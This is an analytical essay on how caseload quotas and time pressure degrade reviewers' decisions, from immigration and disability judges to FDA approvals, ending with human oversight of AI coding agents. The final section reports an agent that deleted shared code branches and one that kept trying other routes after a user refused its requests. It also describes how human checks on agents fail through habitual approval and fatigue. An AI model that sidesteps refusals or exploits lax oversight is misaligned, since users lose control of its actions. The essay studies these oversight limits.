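Grant rates also varied with how a case reached the court. Some applicants had first applied to the government's asylum officers, who turned them down and passed them on to a judge. Judges granted asylum to 76% of this group, compared with 39% of people who applied as a defence against deportation. The families on the fast docket were already facing deportation, so they belong with the second group. TRAC counted 9,841 fast-docket decisions. Without these, the grant rate for the second group rises to about 42%. Comparing the fast docket with only these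 remaining cases narrows the gap between fast and ordinary dockets from 24 percentage points to about 14, before accounting for nationality or detention.

Lawyers also complicate the comparison. Applicants with a lawyer won 49% of the time, and those without won 18%. Adjusting for representation would hide part of the harm of a short deadline, because families with only a few months to prepare have less time to find a lawyer. The 28% success rate also leaves out families who never applied. An earlier national assessment by TRAC found that, among families in closed fast-docket cases, only 34% had a lawyer, 33% filed an asylum application and 7% received asylum.

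TRAC also compared individual judges' refusal rates on the two dockets, but only three judges had decided at least 100 asylum cases on each. A Miami judge refused 97% of applicants on the fast docket and 63% on the ordinary one, and a San Francisco judge refused 55% and 44%. A Los Angeles judge refused fewer on the fast docket, 47% compared with 88%. Three judges are too few to show a general effect, and as TRAC points out, the strength of their cases may have differed between the dockets. Which judge heard a case mattered at least as much as the docket. On San Francisco's fast docket alone, judges' refusal rates ranged from 31% to 78%.

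### Faster appeals in 2002 and 2026

An appeal can correct a hurried judge's mistake, but the Justice Department has also tried to speed up appeals. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft made it the norm for one member of the Board of Immigration Appeals to review a case, instead of the usual three. That member could uphold a judge's decision without giving reasons. Ashcroft also cut the board from 23 positions to 11. Many more people who had lost their appeals then turned to the federal appeals courts.

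The second Trump administration has cut the board again, from 28 members to 15, according to *America Needs Independent, Fair, and Efficient Immigration Courts* (2026), a policy brief by the American Immigration Lawyers Association. Nearly 220,000 appeals were pending at the end of 2025. EOIR (2026) announced in a press release that the board had completed nearly 46,400 cases in the year to September 2026, its highest total in 20 years. Divided among 15 members, that is about 3,100 cases each, or 34 minutes per case in a 1,760-hour year. Staff lawyers and any temporary members increase the time available per case, while cases that three members decide together reduce it.

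Under a rule the department published in February 2026, the board would spend far less time on each appeal. The rule requires the board to dismiss an appeal unless a majority of the permanent members votes within ten days to consider it. It also cuts the deadline for filing most appeals from 30 days to ten. According to the *BIA Interim Final Rule Explainer* (2026) from NIPNLG, a group that supports immigrants' lawyers, people also lose any argument they leave out of the first notice of appeal.

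Dismissal is thus the default. At least eight of the 15 members have to be persuaded before an appeal can go ahead, so an appeal that nobody reads fails automatically. If 40,000 appeals arrived in a year, and every member looked at every one and did no other work, each member would have about two minutes and 40 seconds per appeal. At ordinary reading speed, that is enough for about 630 words, which might cover a short notice of appeal but not the record of the hearing.

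A federal court stopped the main changes on 8 March 2026, the day before they were due to start. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), Judge Randolph Moss of the US District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the automatic dismissals and the ten-day deadline. Townhall, a conservative news site, reported that he objected because the department had not first given the public a chance to comment, so he did not need to find that a ten-day deadline is too short.

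The department has since collected comments and issued a final version with minor changes. It takes effect on 17 December 2026, according to NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). People who miss the new deadline will have few acceptable excuses. Lerner (2026), in *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*, a note from an immigration law firm, reports that the board has just ruled that fairness is not a ground for extending the deadline.

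If the rule survives, the number of successful appeals will become a poor measure of judges' accuracy. The board would consider fewer cases, so a hurried judge could make more mistakes, have fewer of them overturned, and easily meet the old 15% limit.

### Record output and record refusals

EOIR revoked individual quotas in October 2021 and has not brought them back. Its acting director, Sirce Owen, instead set goals for whole courts in *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (2025). Each court should complete 95% of new cases within 60 days if the person is detained and within a year otherwise, and should finish 95% of full hearings on the first scheduled date.

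The memo's goals apply only to cases filed or reopened after it took effect. AILA overlooks this when it calls the one-year goal mathematically impossible on the grounds that pending cases have already waited an average of 636 days. Still, old and new cases compete for the same judges, so a court could meet the goal for new cases by leaving the old ones to wait.

Owen rejects the word "quotas" even for the 2018 targets, and argues that judges can easily complete 700 cases a year. In fiscal 2024, with no quota, 735 judges completed an average of 958 cases each. This is good evidence that 700 was not extreme for the courts as a whole. It is weaker evidence about contested cases, because a completion may also be an order that ends the proceedings without deciding whether someone qualifies for asylum.

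| Cases per judge in a year | Hours per case in a 1,760-hour year |
|---|---|
| 700 (the 2018 quota) | 2.5 |
| 958 (fiscal 2024 average) | 1.8 |
| About 1,300 (fiscal 2026, rough estimate) | 1.3 |

The last row divides the nearly 974,000 cases that EOIR reported for fiscal 2026 by the 743 judges who decided asylum cases that year. The result is approximate because many judges joined or left during the year. The mix of cases also changed in 2025, when immigration officers began asking judges to dismiss cases so that officers could arrest people at court and deport them by a quicker route. A judge can grant such a request in minutes, and each dismissal counts as a completion.

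Asylum refusals reached a record in the same year. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges decided more than 14,000 cases in June 2026, refusing 94.1% of applicants and granting asylum to 771 people. The grant rate was 32% at the end of Biden's term, down from over 50% earlier in the term.

The fall in the grant rate is not good evidence that judges refuse more people because they decide faster. If judges had merely added thousands of hasty refusals to their usual work, the number of people granted asylum would have stayed about the same, but it fell to less than a quarter of its level three years earlier. The grant rate also kept falling, apart from monthly ups and downs, when output dropped for a time after the administration fired many judges. In late 2025 judges made 8,800 asylum decisions a month, only slightly more than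 at the end of the Biden administration.

Turnover among the judges is a more obvious cause. Over fiscal 2025 and 2026, 279 judges were fired or resigned, equal to 38% of those in post at the end of fiscal 2024. Only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 had served before Trump returned to office. AILA says the department advertised for "deportation judges" and trained new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. AILA represents the lawyers who argue against deportation, so its account is partisan. If it is accurate, judges trained this way might refuse most applicants however long they had for each case.

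The replacement of judges does not fully explain the rise in asylum denials either. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and among those judges the average increase was 33 percentage points. These judges had seen colleagues lose their jobs. Owen's memo also states that a judge's performance ratings cannot replace the attorney general's own judgment about who should remain. A judge could reasonably fear dismissal even without a numerical target.

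The law also changed in September 2026, when the appeals board overruled a 25-year-old precedent that had limited orders in absentia against people who never received a mailed notice. Law360's *BIA Scraps Precedent Limiting In Absentia Removal Orders* explains that officials may now rely on the most recent address on file. Some judges who issue more of these orders will simply be following the new precedent. The number of orders also depends on how many people miss their hearings. Removal orders for failing to appear rose by nearly 40% in 2025, and AILA blames courthouse arrests for frightening people away.

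National figures for 2026 can't isolate the effect of time per case because so many things changed at once. Comparing the same judges in busy and quiet months, with similar applicants and under the same precedents, would come closer.

### The government's case for speed

The backlog was about 650,000 cases when the department began planning the 2018 targets, and GAO had already recommended performance measures with goals for completing cases. Owen argues that almost every American trial court uses such measures and that they are necessary to evaluate how well a court decides its cases.

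Delay harms applicants with good claims. In fiscal 2022, 56% of asylum decisions came more than three years after the case began. Someone who has fled persecution may spend those years unable to bring over a husband or child, while witnesses move away and memories fade. Applicants in detention stay locked up longer when their hearings are delayed. People with weak claims gain most from a slow court, because they can stay in the country while they wait.

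It is doubtful that the quota reduced delay. Blasingame and colleagues note that the backlog grew from about 650,000 in 2018 to more than two million by 2024. This doesn't prove that the quota failed, because it lasted only three years, the pandemic closed courts during that time, and the backlog might have grown faster without it. Since January 2025, EOIR has cut the backlog by more than 678,000 cases, and it hired over 300 permanent judges in fiscal 2026. Hiring judges or receiving fewer new cases can shorten the queue without cutting the time each judge has for a case.

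The 2018 plan used one number to pursue two separate policies, a shorter wait for a hearing and a shorter hearing. An applicant who already has a lawyer and documents may want a hearing next month, with a full day to present the case, while one who arrived last week may need a year to prepare. Judges used to postpone cases that were not ready, but according to AILA they now face pressure to refuse a postponement that would put EOIR's deadlines at risk.

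## What else do quotas and productivity scores do to reviewers' decisions?

The immigration judges' quota counted every case they completed, but a careless decision was usually discovered only if someone appealed and won. Many other reviewers' employers can likewise count decisions exactly but rarely see how carefully reviewers make them. A quota can therefore make reviewers less careful, and it may also lead them to favour whichever decision takes less work.

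### Why counting cases reduces care

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. A worker divides limited effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer rewards a measurable task more, the worker does more of it and spends less time on the rest. The model can explain why a firm might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

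Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day, and 5% of the cases are wrong. A careful check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of the wrong cases, while a quick check takes four minutes and catches 30%. The employer gains $2 from each decided case and loses $50 on each missed error.

| Result per day | Careful checks | Quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 40 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 1.6 | 1.5 |
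| Errors missed | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Value to the employer, before wages | $60 | $25 |
| Reviewer's bonus at $1 per case | $40 | $100 |

On a fixed wage, a reviewer who takes some pride in the work will check carefully. With the bonus, checking carefully costs the reviewer $60 a day. A quota of 80 cases a day, with dismissal for anyone who falls short, would also push the reviewer to check less carefully. To correct this, the employer would need to count missed errors as well as cases. Counting the cases more accurately would not help, because that count was already right.

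Quick checks are sometimes the better choice for the employer. If each missed error costs the employer $10, quick checks are worth $165 a day and careful checks $76. The two are equally valuable when an error costs about $39. But a wrong insurance denial or deportation harms the patient or the immigrant far more than it harms the organisation, so a quota that makes sense for the employer may still be much too high.

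### Which way do hurried decisions lean?

The model predicts that reviewers will take less care, but not which mistakes they will make. The evidence so far suggests a hypothesis: under pressure, reviewers drift towards the decision that takes the least work or is least likely to be questioned. The moderator in India could remove a post in half as many steps as she needed to down-rank it. Patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time, while immigration judges ordered more removals after their quota began, so haste does not generally make reviewers more lenient or more strict.

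This hypothesis can explain almost anything if we decide which outcome was easiest after seeing the results, so a fair test needs a prediction made in advance. American judges have made two such predictions, one about federal appeals courts and one about disability benefits.

### Appeals courts flooded with cases

To reverse a ruling, a federal appeals court has to find a mistake and explain it, while affirming leaves the ruling as it was. In 1996 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that heavy caseloads had probably made appeals courts defer more to trial judges.

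*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) tested this idea using a surge in court caseloads. Attorney General Ashcroft's 2002 changes to immigration appeals sent tens of thousands of cases to the federal appeals courts, mostly to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast. Caseloads in those two circuits rose by more than 40%, while other circuits saw much smaller increases.

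Huang left out the immigration cases and looked at civil appeals, which cover unrelated disputes such as copyright and civil rights. The two flooded courts began to reverse trial judges less often, while the reversal rate in nine other circuits stayed fairly flat. The immigration cases went straight to the appeals courts, so they could not have changed how trial judges handled civil cases. The number of civil appeals did not change abruptly either.

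The Second Circuit had also been short of judges a few years earlier, with five of its 13 seats vacant by the spring of 1998. Reversals fell sharply during the shortage and recovered after four new judges arrived later that year. Politics is unlikely to explain this, because both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

These results support the hypothesis, though the effect may be small. A later analysis estimated that the Second Circuit's civil reversal rate fell by 1.3 percentage points, and found that the Ninth Circuit's decisions had not suffered in the same way. Huang's data do not identify individual judges, so law clerks, staff lawyers or the way the courts sorted cases could have caused the change. Fewer reversals also do not necessarily mean worse decisions, since some of the earlier reversals may have been mistaken.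 But if Huang is right, some people lost civil appeals because the court had too many immigration cases.

### Social Security's 500 to 700 decisions a year

People denied disability benefits by the Social Security Administration (SSA) can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The roughly 1,350 judges work for the agency, but the law partly protects their independence. In October 2007, the agency's chief judge asked each of them to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year to reduce a backlog. In a 1,760-hour working year, that allows 2.5 to 3.5 hours per case, including the hearing.

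GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) found no record of how the agency had chosen these numbers. Officials said most judges were already issuing at least 500 decisions. Only 43% did so in fiscal 2007, though that figure includes judges who worked for part of the year. By 2021 the average case file had become five times as large, but the goal had not changed. Of 54 judges GAO surveyed in six offices, 47 considered the goal too high.

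The agency calls the goal an expectation, but it can penalize judges who fall behind. From 2008 to 2020 it reprimanded 48 judges over productivity or performance, two of whom later lost their jobs. Judges told GAO that the main penalty was losing permission to work from home. The three other agencies with the most judges of this kind set no such output goals for individual judges.

The judges' union sued Social Security over case quotas in 2013. *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'* (Ohlemacher, 2013) reported the union's central claim that judges sometimes granted benefits they would otherwise have refused, because granting was faster. A claimant who wins has no reason to go to court, so the judge does not need to write a decision that would survive an appeal. A judge can also grant benefits on the written file without holding a hearing. Courthouse News pointed out that the union's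 president weakened the claim by saying that he had never granted benefits to save time and could not name a judge who had, but few judges would want to admit it or accuse a colleague.

Posner (2015) wrote the opinion that rejected the case, *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin*. He assumed for the sake of argument that the goal was a quota and that it led to more grants. He reasoned that the agency wanted faster decisions, not more generous ones, and that the law did not protect judges from an "incidental and unintentional effect" of their working conditions. He compared them to workers on a poultry line who debone chickens less thoroughly when the belt speeds up. He accepted that a limit of 15 minutes per hearing might raise a serious constitutional problem, but the judges had two and a half hours.

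### Did the goal lead to more grants?

Posner noted evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also grant benefits more often. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, describes an "iron triangle" of high approval rates, high output and poor decisions. Neither shows that working faster causes judges to grant more often. If grants take less time, a judge who is generous for other reasons will finish more cases, and judges' recent leniency does help predict their output.

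The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) has the same weakness. It identified 44 judges who, in at least two years between 2007 and 2013, had completed 700 or more cases and granted at least 85% of claims. The auditors examined 275 of the claims these judges granted and estimated that 38, or 14%, should have been refused. That rate implies about 24,900 wrong decisions among all 180,000 of the judges' grants, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

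The estimate is uncertain. The agency's own quality reviewers would have overturned only five of the sampled grants outright and sent 108 back to the judge. The auditors had to estimate how many of those 108 would have ended in refusal. The auditors also did not examine a similar sample from slower judges, so we can't tell how much of the 14% is due to speed.

In *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, Shumway and Wilson (2022) studied what happened when a judge retired and left colleagues with more work, rather than comparing fast judges with slow ones. The remaining judges decided 5% more cases for six months, which would mean seven to ten minutes less per case at the pace the agency expected. With the mix of cases held constant, the share of decisions in the claimant's favour fell by 1%. Shumway and Wilson estimate that 16,600 people missed out on benefits as a result.

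That is the opposite of what the union predicted. The effect is small and comes from a modest increase in work, so a much higher quota might still lead to more grants. But it reveals an ambiguity in the hypothesis, because "least work" can mean two things. A grant takes less work to write, but a refusal takes less work to reach because claimants have to prove that they are disabled. A judge who has no time to find the crucial page in a long medical file may refuse a valid claim.

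At the patent office and in the appeals courts, a shortage of time favours granting the patent or affirming the ruling, whether the time is needed to study the file or to write the decision. The hypothesis makes a clear prediction only in places like these. In disability hearings, the prediction depends on which of the two tasks the judge is short of time for.

### Decisions that nobody questions

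The history of disability grants suggests that scrutiny can matter more than effort. According to NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals*, judges granted over 70% of claims in 2008 but around 50% in 2014. The goal of 500 to 700 decisions applied throughout, so it cannot have been the main cause of the fall.

During those years the agency retrained judges and looked for those who granted or refused nearly every case. It also began checking a sample of grants before paying them, so a quick grant was no longer the safest choice. CBPP, a research institute that studies social programmes, reports that the number of judges with unusually high grant rates fell from about 30 in 2007–2009 to seven in 2013.

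As scrutiny increased, the agency also assigned fewer cases to each judge, and the recession brought more applications from people who had lost their jobs, whose claims may have been weaker. NBER attributes about a third of the fall in the grant rate to new training and turnover among judges. GAO found in 2017 that the share of backlogged claims in an office did not appear to be related to its grant rate, which is further evidence against a strong effect of pressure in either direction.

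### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can also lower the quality of decisions without favouring one outcome. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide on most applications by a set date. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To* gives the target as deciding on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

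*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before the FDA's drug-review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and others again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems.

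Difficult applications may be more likely to last until the deadline, just as the chess players spent longest on the positions that confused them. But KFF Health News reports that drugs had fewer safety problems when the FDA took extra time, and those applications were presumably difficult too. Haste is therefore a reasonable explanation for at least part of the difference.

Staff at the FDA and the patent office had to decide something by a certain date, and some of them seem to have decided before they were ready. The research does not show that this made approval more likely. The FDA can meet its deadline by turning a drug down or asking the company for more evidence, and Carpenter and his co-authors studied only approved drugs. At the patent office, an approaching deadline tended to produce weak rejections.

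### Long queues and shrinking timers

People also speed up when nobody has set a quota. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied heart and chest surgery teams, as well as hospital staff who move patients between departments. When the transport staff's workload rose by 20%, they took 30 seconds less per trip. A 10% rise in the surgical unit's workload shortened patients' stays by two days.

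Staff slowed down again after long periods of heavy work, and a 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood that a surgical patient died. None of these people were reviewers, but the Social Security judges responded similarly by deciding more cases after a colleague left. Abolishing a quota will therefore not restore the time per case if the queue stays just as long.

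An employer can also reduce the time directly, as the contractor GlobalLogic did with people who rate the answers of Google's AI systems. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one rater there at first had 30 minutes for each task and later had 15. In those 15 minutes the rater had to read, fact-check and score answers of about 500 words, sometimes more.

Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so the time left for checking fell from 28 minutes to 13, or from 26 to 11 if the task was to compare two such answers. Raters who run out of time before they finish checking still have to give a score, and may rate a false but fluent answer highly. The rater told the newspaper that the tighter limit had raised doubts about the quality of the work, but nobody has published error rates for the two time limits.

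### When speed does little harm

Counting cases can reveal serious problems. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of ALJ Workload Trends*, judges completed between one and 3,620 cases each in fiscal 2010. Some of those with few cases were new or had other duties. But a judge with 3,620 cases in a 1,760-hour year would have had 29 minutes for each, and the agency might not have noticed without a count. The auditors also used counts to find the 44 unusual judges, 15 of whom had faced disciplinary or other administrative action. An agency can use counts to decide whose work to examine more closely without setting a target for everyone.

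Slow decisions also harm people who need the benefits. GAO found that 1.2% of people who appealed a refusal between fiscal 2008 and 2019 died before receiving a final decision, and that 1.3% of those who appealed between 2014 and 2019 went bankrupt. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) found that applying for disability benefits, including the wait, reduced borderline applicants' later employment by twice as much as earlier research had suggested. A judge who spends an extra hour on every file may decide those cases better while other claimants wait longer.

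An organisation can sometimes shorten the wait without rushing anyone's judgment. The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, but company fees had also paid for more reviewers, so each application did not necessarily get less work. Social Security judges told GAO that they could work faster when support staff had prepared the file properly. Patent examiners saved time by negotiating with applicants early, with no clear loss of quality. In these cases, the time saved had gone to waiting, searching or repeated correspondence. A quota is more dangerous when reviewers have already cut such work and can meet the quota only by examining less.

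It also matters whether anyone checks both grants and refusals. Social Security's checks on grants probably prevented many wrong grants, but without similar checks on refusals, the agency could not tell how many wrong refusals had replaced them.

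## Can people keep up with approving what AI agents do and write?

Programmers who supervise AI agents may have no quota, but the agents can produce cases faster than a person can examine them. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It repeatedly plans a step, uses the tools to carry it out and checks the result. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs, run commands and change files on a programmer's computer.

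### Permission prompts and code review

People usually review this work at two points. The first is the permission prompt, where the agent shows the user a command before running it and the user allows or refuses it. A mistake here can do damage within seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared repository.

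The second point is code review. The finished changes go into a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the project's main code. A reviewer can comment, ask for changes or approve. Programmers can usually undo a merge, but a fault may do harm for months before anyone notices.

At both points, approving usually takes less work than refusing. A user who refuses a command may have to work out what the agent should do instead, and the agent may carry on anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several requests, only for the agent to try a different approach. The user could not tell whether the agent was still within the limits they had tried to set.

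### More agents, same reviewer

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once. Suppose each agent asks for permission every three minutes and finishes one change an hour, which takes 20 minutes to review. One agent leaves its supervisor plenty of time, but four produce a permission prompt every 45 seconds and 80 minutes of code review every hour. Starting another agent takes moments, far less time than hiring another reviewer.

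Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 reports that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). If engineers review one another's work, each has to review, on average, as much code as they contribute. If reviewing a day's code took an engineer 20 minutes in 2024, it would now take more than 15 hours at the same pace.

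The amount of code is only a rough measure of the work of reviewing it, because a thousand lines of repetitive tests may need less thought than ten lines that handle payments. But people probably could not read 45 times as much code as closely as before.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A March 2026 article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them.

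The approval rate alone can't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of all commands. A poor reviewer who stops 14% of the dangerous commands and 2.9% of the safe ones approves fewer, 97%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

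Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer decisions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to permit almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched to approving everything automatically, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a decision. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the user can't tell from the command what the script will do. Spending longer on such a prompt would not help unless the user also opened the script.

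### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic used a seeded case to find out how carefully people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who got through that many prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early in a session.

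The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing prompts with an automated check that it sells as part of its product. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a detection rate of 13.6% could rise a lot and still be low.

### Who reviews AI-written code?

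Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They found that 61% received no review and only AI reviewed most of the rest. People reviewed 16% of the total.

That doesn't mean that people neglect AI-written code in particular. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part about equally often in both:

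| Review received | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person | 30% | 31% |
| People only (part of the row above) | 6% | 17% |

When people reviewed code written by AI agents, 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 2% when they reviewed code written by people. Counting human comments would therefore overstate how much independent examination AI-written code gets.

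More recent data suggest that projects have become more careful. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for people's.

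These times include waiting, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. Reviews of agents' work also seem thinner, with no comments on 50% of their pull requests, compared with 38% of people's. In 40% of cases, the only person involved was the one who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this person can count either as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. Independent review is more common for AI-written code than for human-written code if they count as a reviewer, and less common if they count as an author.

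*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in the queue. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so these reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

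Yu and colleagues think the most likely reason reviewers approved more and commented less is habit under a growing workload. But they had no measure of the code's quality, which may have improved, since all the agents received updates during the study. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The strong link between the two changes is weak evidence of haste, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on.

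Their results and those of Agarwal and colleagues can both be right, because a project can have people review more of its pull requests but look at each one less closely. Not all the data suggest lighter reviews, however. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

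None of these studies measured how many faults reviewers missed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Looks Fine to Me* by giving 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect, in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

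The reviewers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the bad reviews.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than the required checks, but often what they added could not have revealed the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

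| How far the review got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Total with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did anything beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means. In five attempts, the evidence of the defect was on the screen, but the participant did not recognise it.

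Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on attempts where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. As with colonoscopies, they probably spent part of the extra time dealing with what they had found. Knowledge seems to have mattered too, since the six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups were small. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

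After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they targeted the checks better and better understood the results. Some of the improvement may come from practice, but the result still suggests that telling reviewers what they missed can help even if they get no more time.

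The tasks were small, and one participant said they seemed too unimportant to deserve much effort. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the average of 39% is a poor guide to how reviewers perform in general.

### When decisions outpace verification

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares G, the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly verify them. This is Naito's capacity condition expressed as rates.

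When G is well above H, they argue, reviewers stop judging the change itself and rely on substitutes, such as a pass from the automatic tests. They call this ritual review. The reviewer's name is on the approval, but nobody both understood the change and had the authority to approve it, a gap the title calls a "responsibility vacuum".

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automatic tests make this worse, because each test gives reviewers another green tick to rely on but no more time to read the code. One of Dissanayake's participants assumed the solution was correct because the tests had passed. But a new test can also turn a silent defect into a visible failure, which Dissanayake's participants noticed easily. More tests could therefore reduce faults even if reviewers understand less of what they approve.

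The paper contains no data. It describes the change to ritual review as a sudden transition at some ratio of G to H, but doesn't estimate the ratio. The evidence from other fields includes both gradual losses and sharp drops. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that careless approval can begin long before a reviewer runs out of time. The paper proposes making someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or for the system, because a signature on each change no longer means much.

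Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also makes people worse at supervising them over time. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step, and they get less practice at the work they must check. If H falls as people lose their skills, even a constant number of agents can become too many. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills, and having agents pause at well-chosen points.

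This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from general use of AI. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse at catching silent defects, which counts slightly against the paper's argument, but they did not follow anyone over time.

### A simulation of reviewer fatigue

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve more actions could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this with a simulation of 125 actions by coding agents. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave most of the actions a risk score, passed the low-scoring ones and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer.

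The reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and C, the reviewer's capacity:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until the 65th, and from that point on the reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions.

| Capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the software escalates everything |
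|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions through, compared with 35 at the best setting. The software misses some dangerous actions at that setting, but the reviewer is less tired when reviewing the others.

This result follows largely from the formula. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. A reviewer who never tired would catch everything if the software escalated every action. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, but a real one could take a break. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, so the percentages can't be applied to a real office.

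The results for Anthropic's testers are consistent with a decline, but from about 17%, not 100%. In a similar simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the best policy depended on the assumed level of fatigue. It concludes that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

### Leaving routine approvals to software

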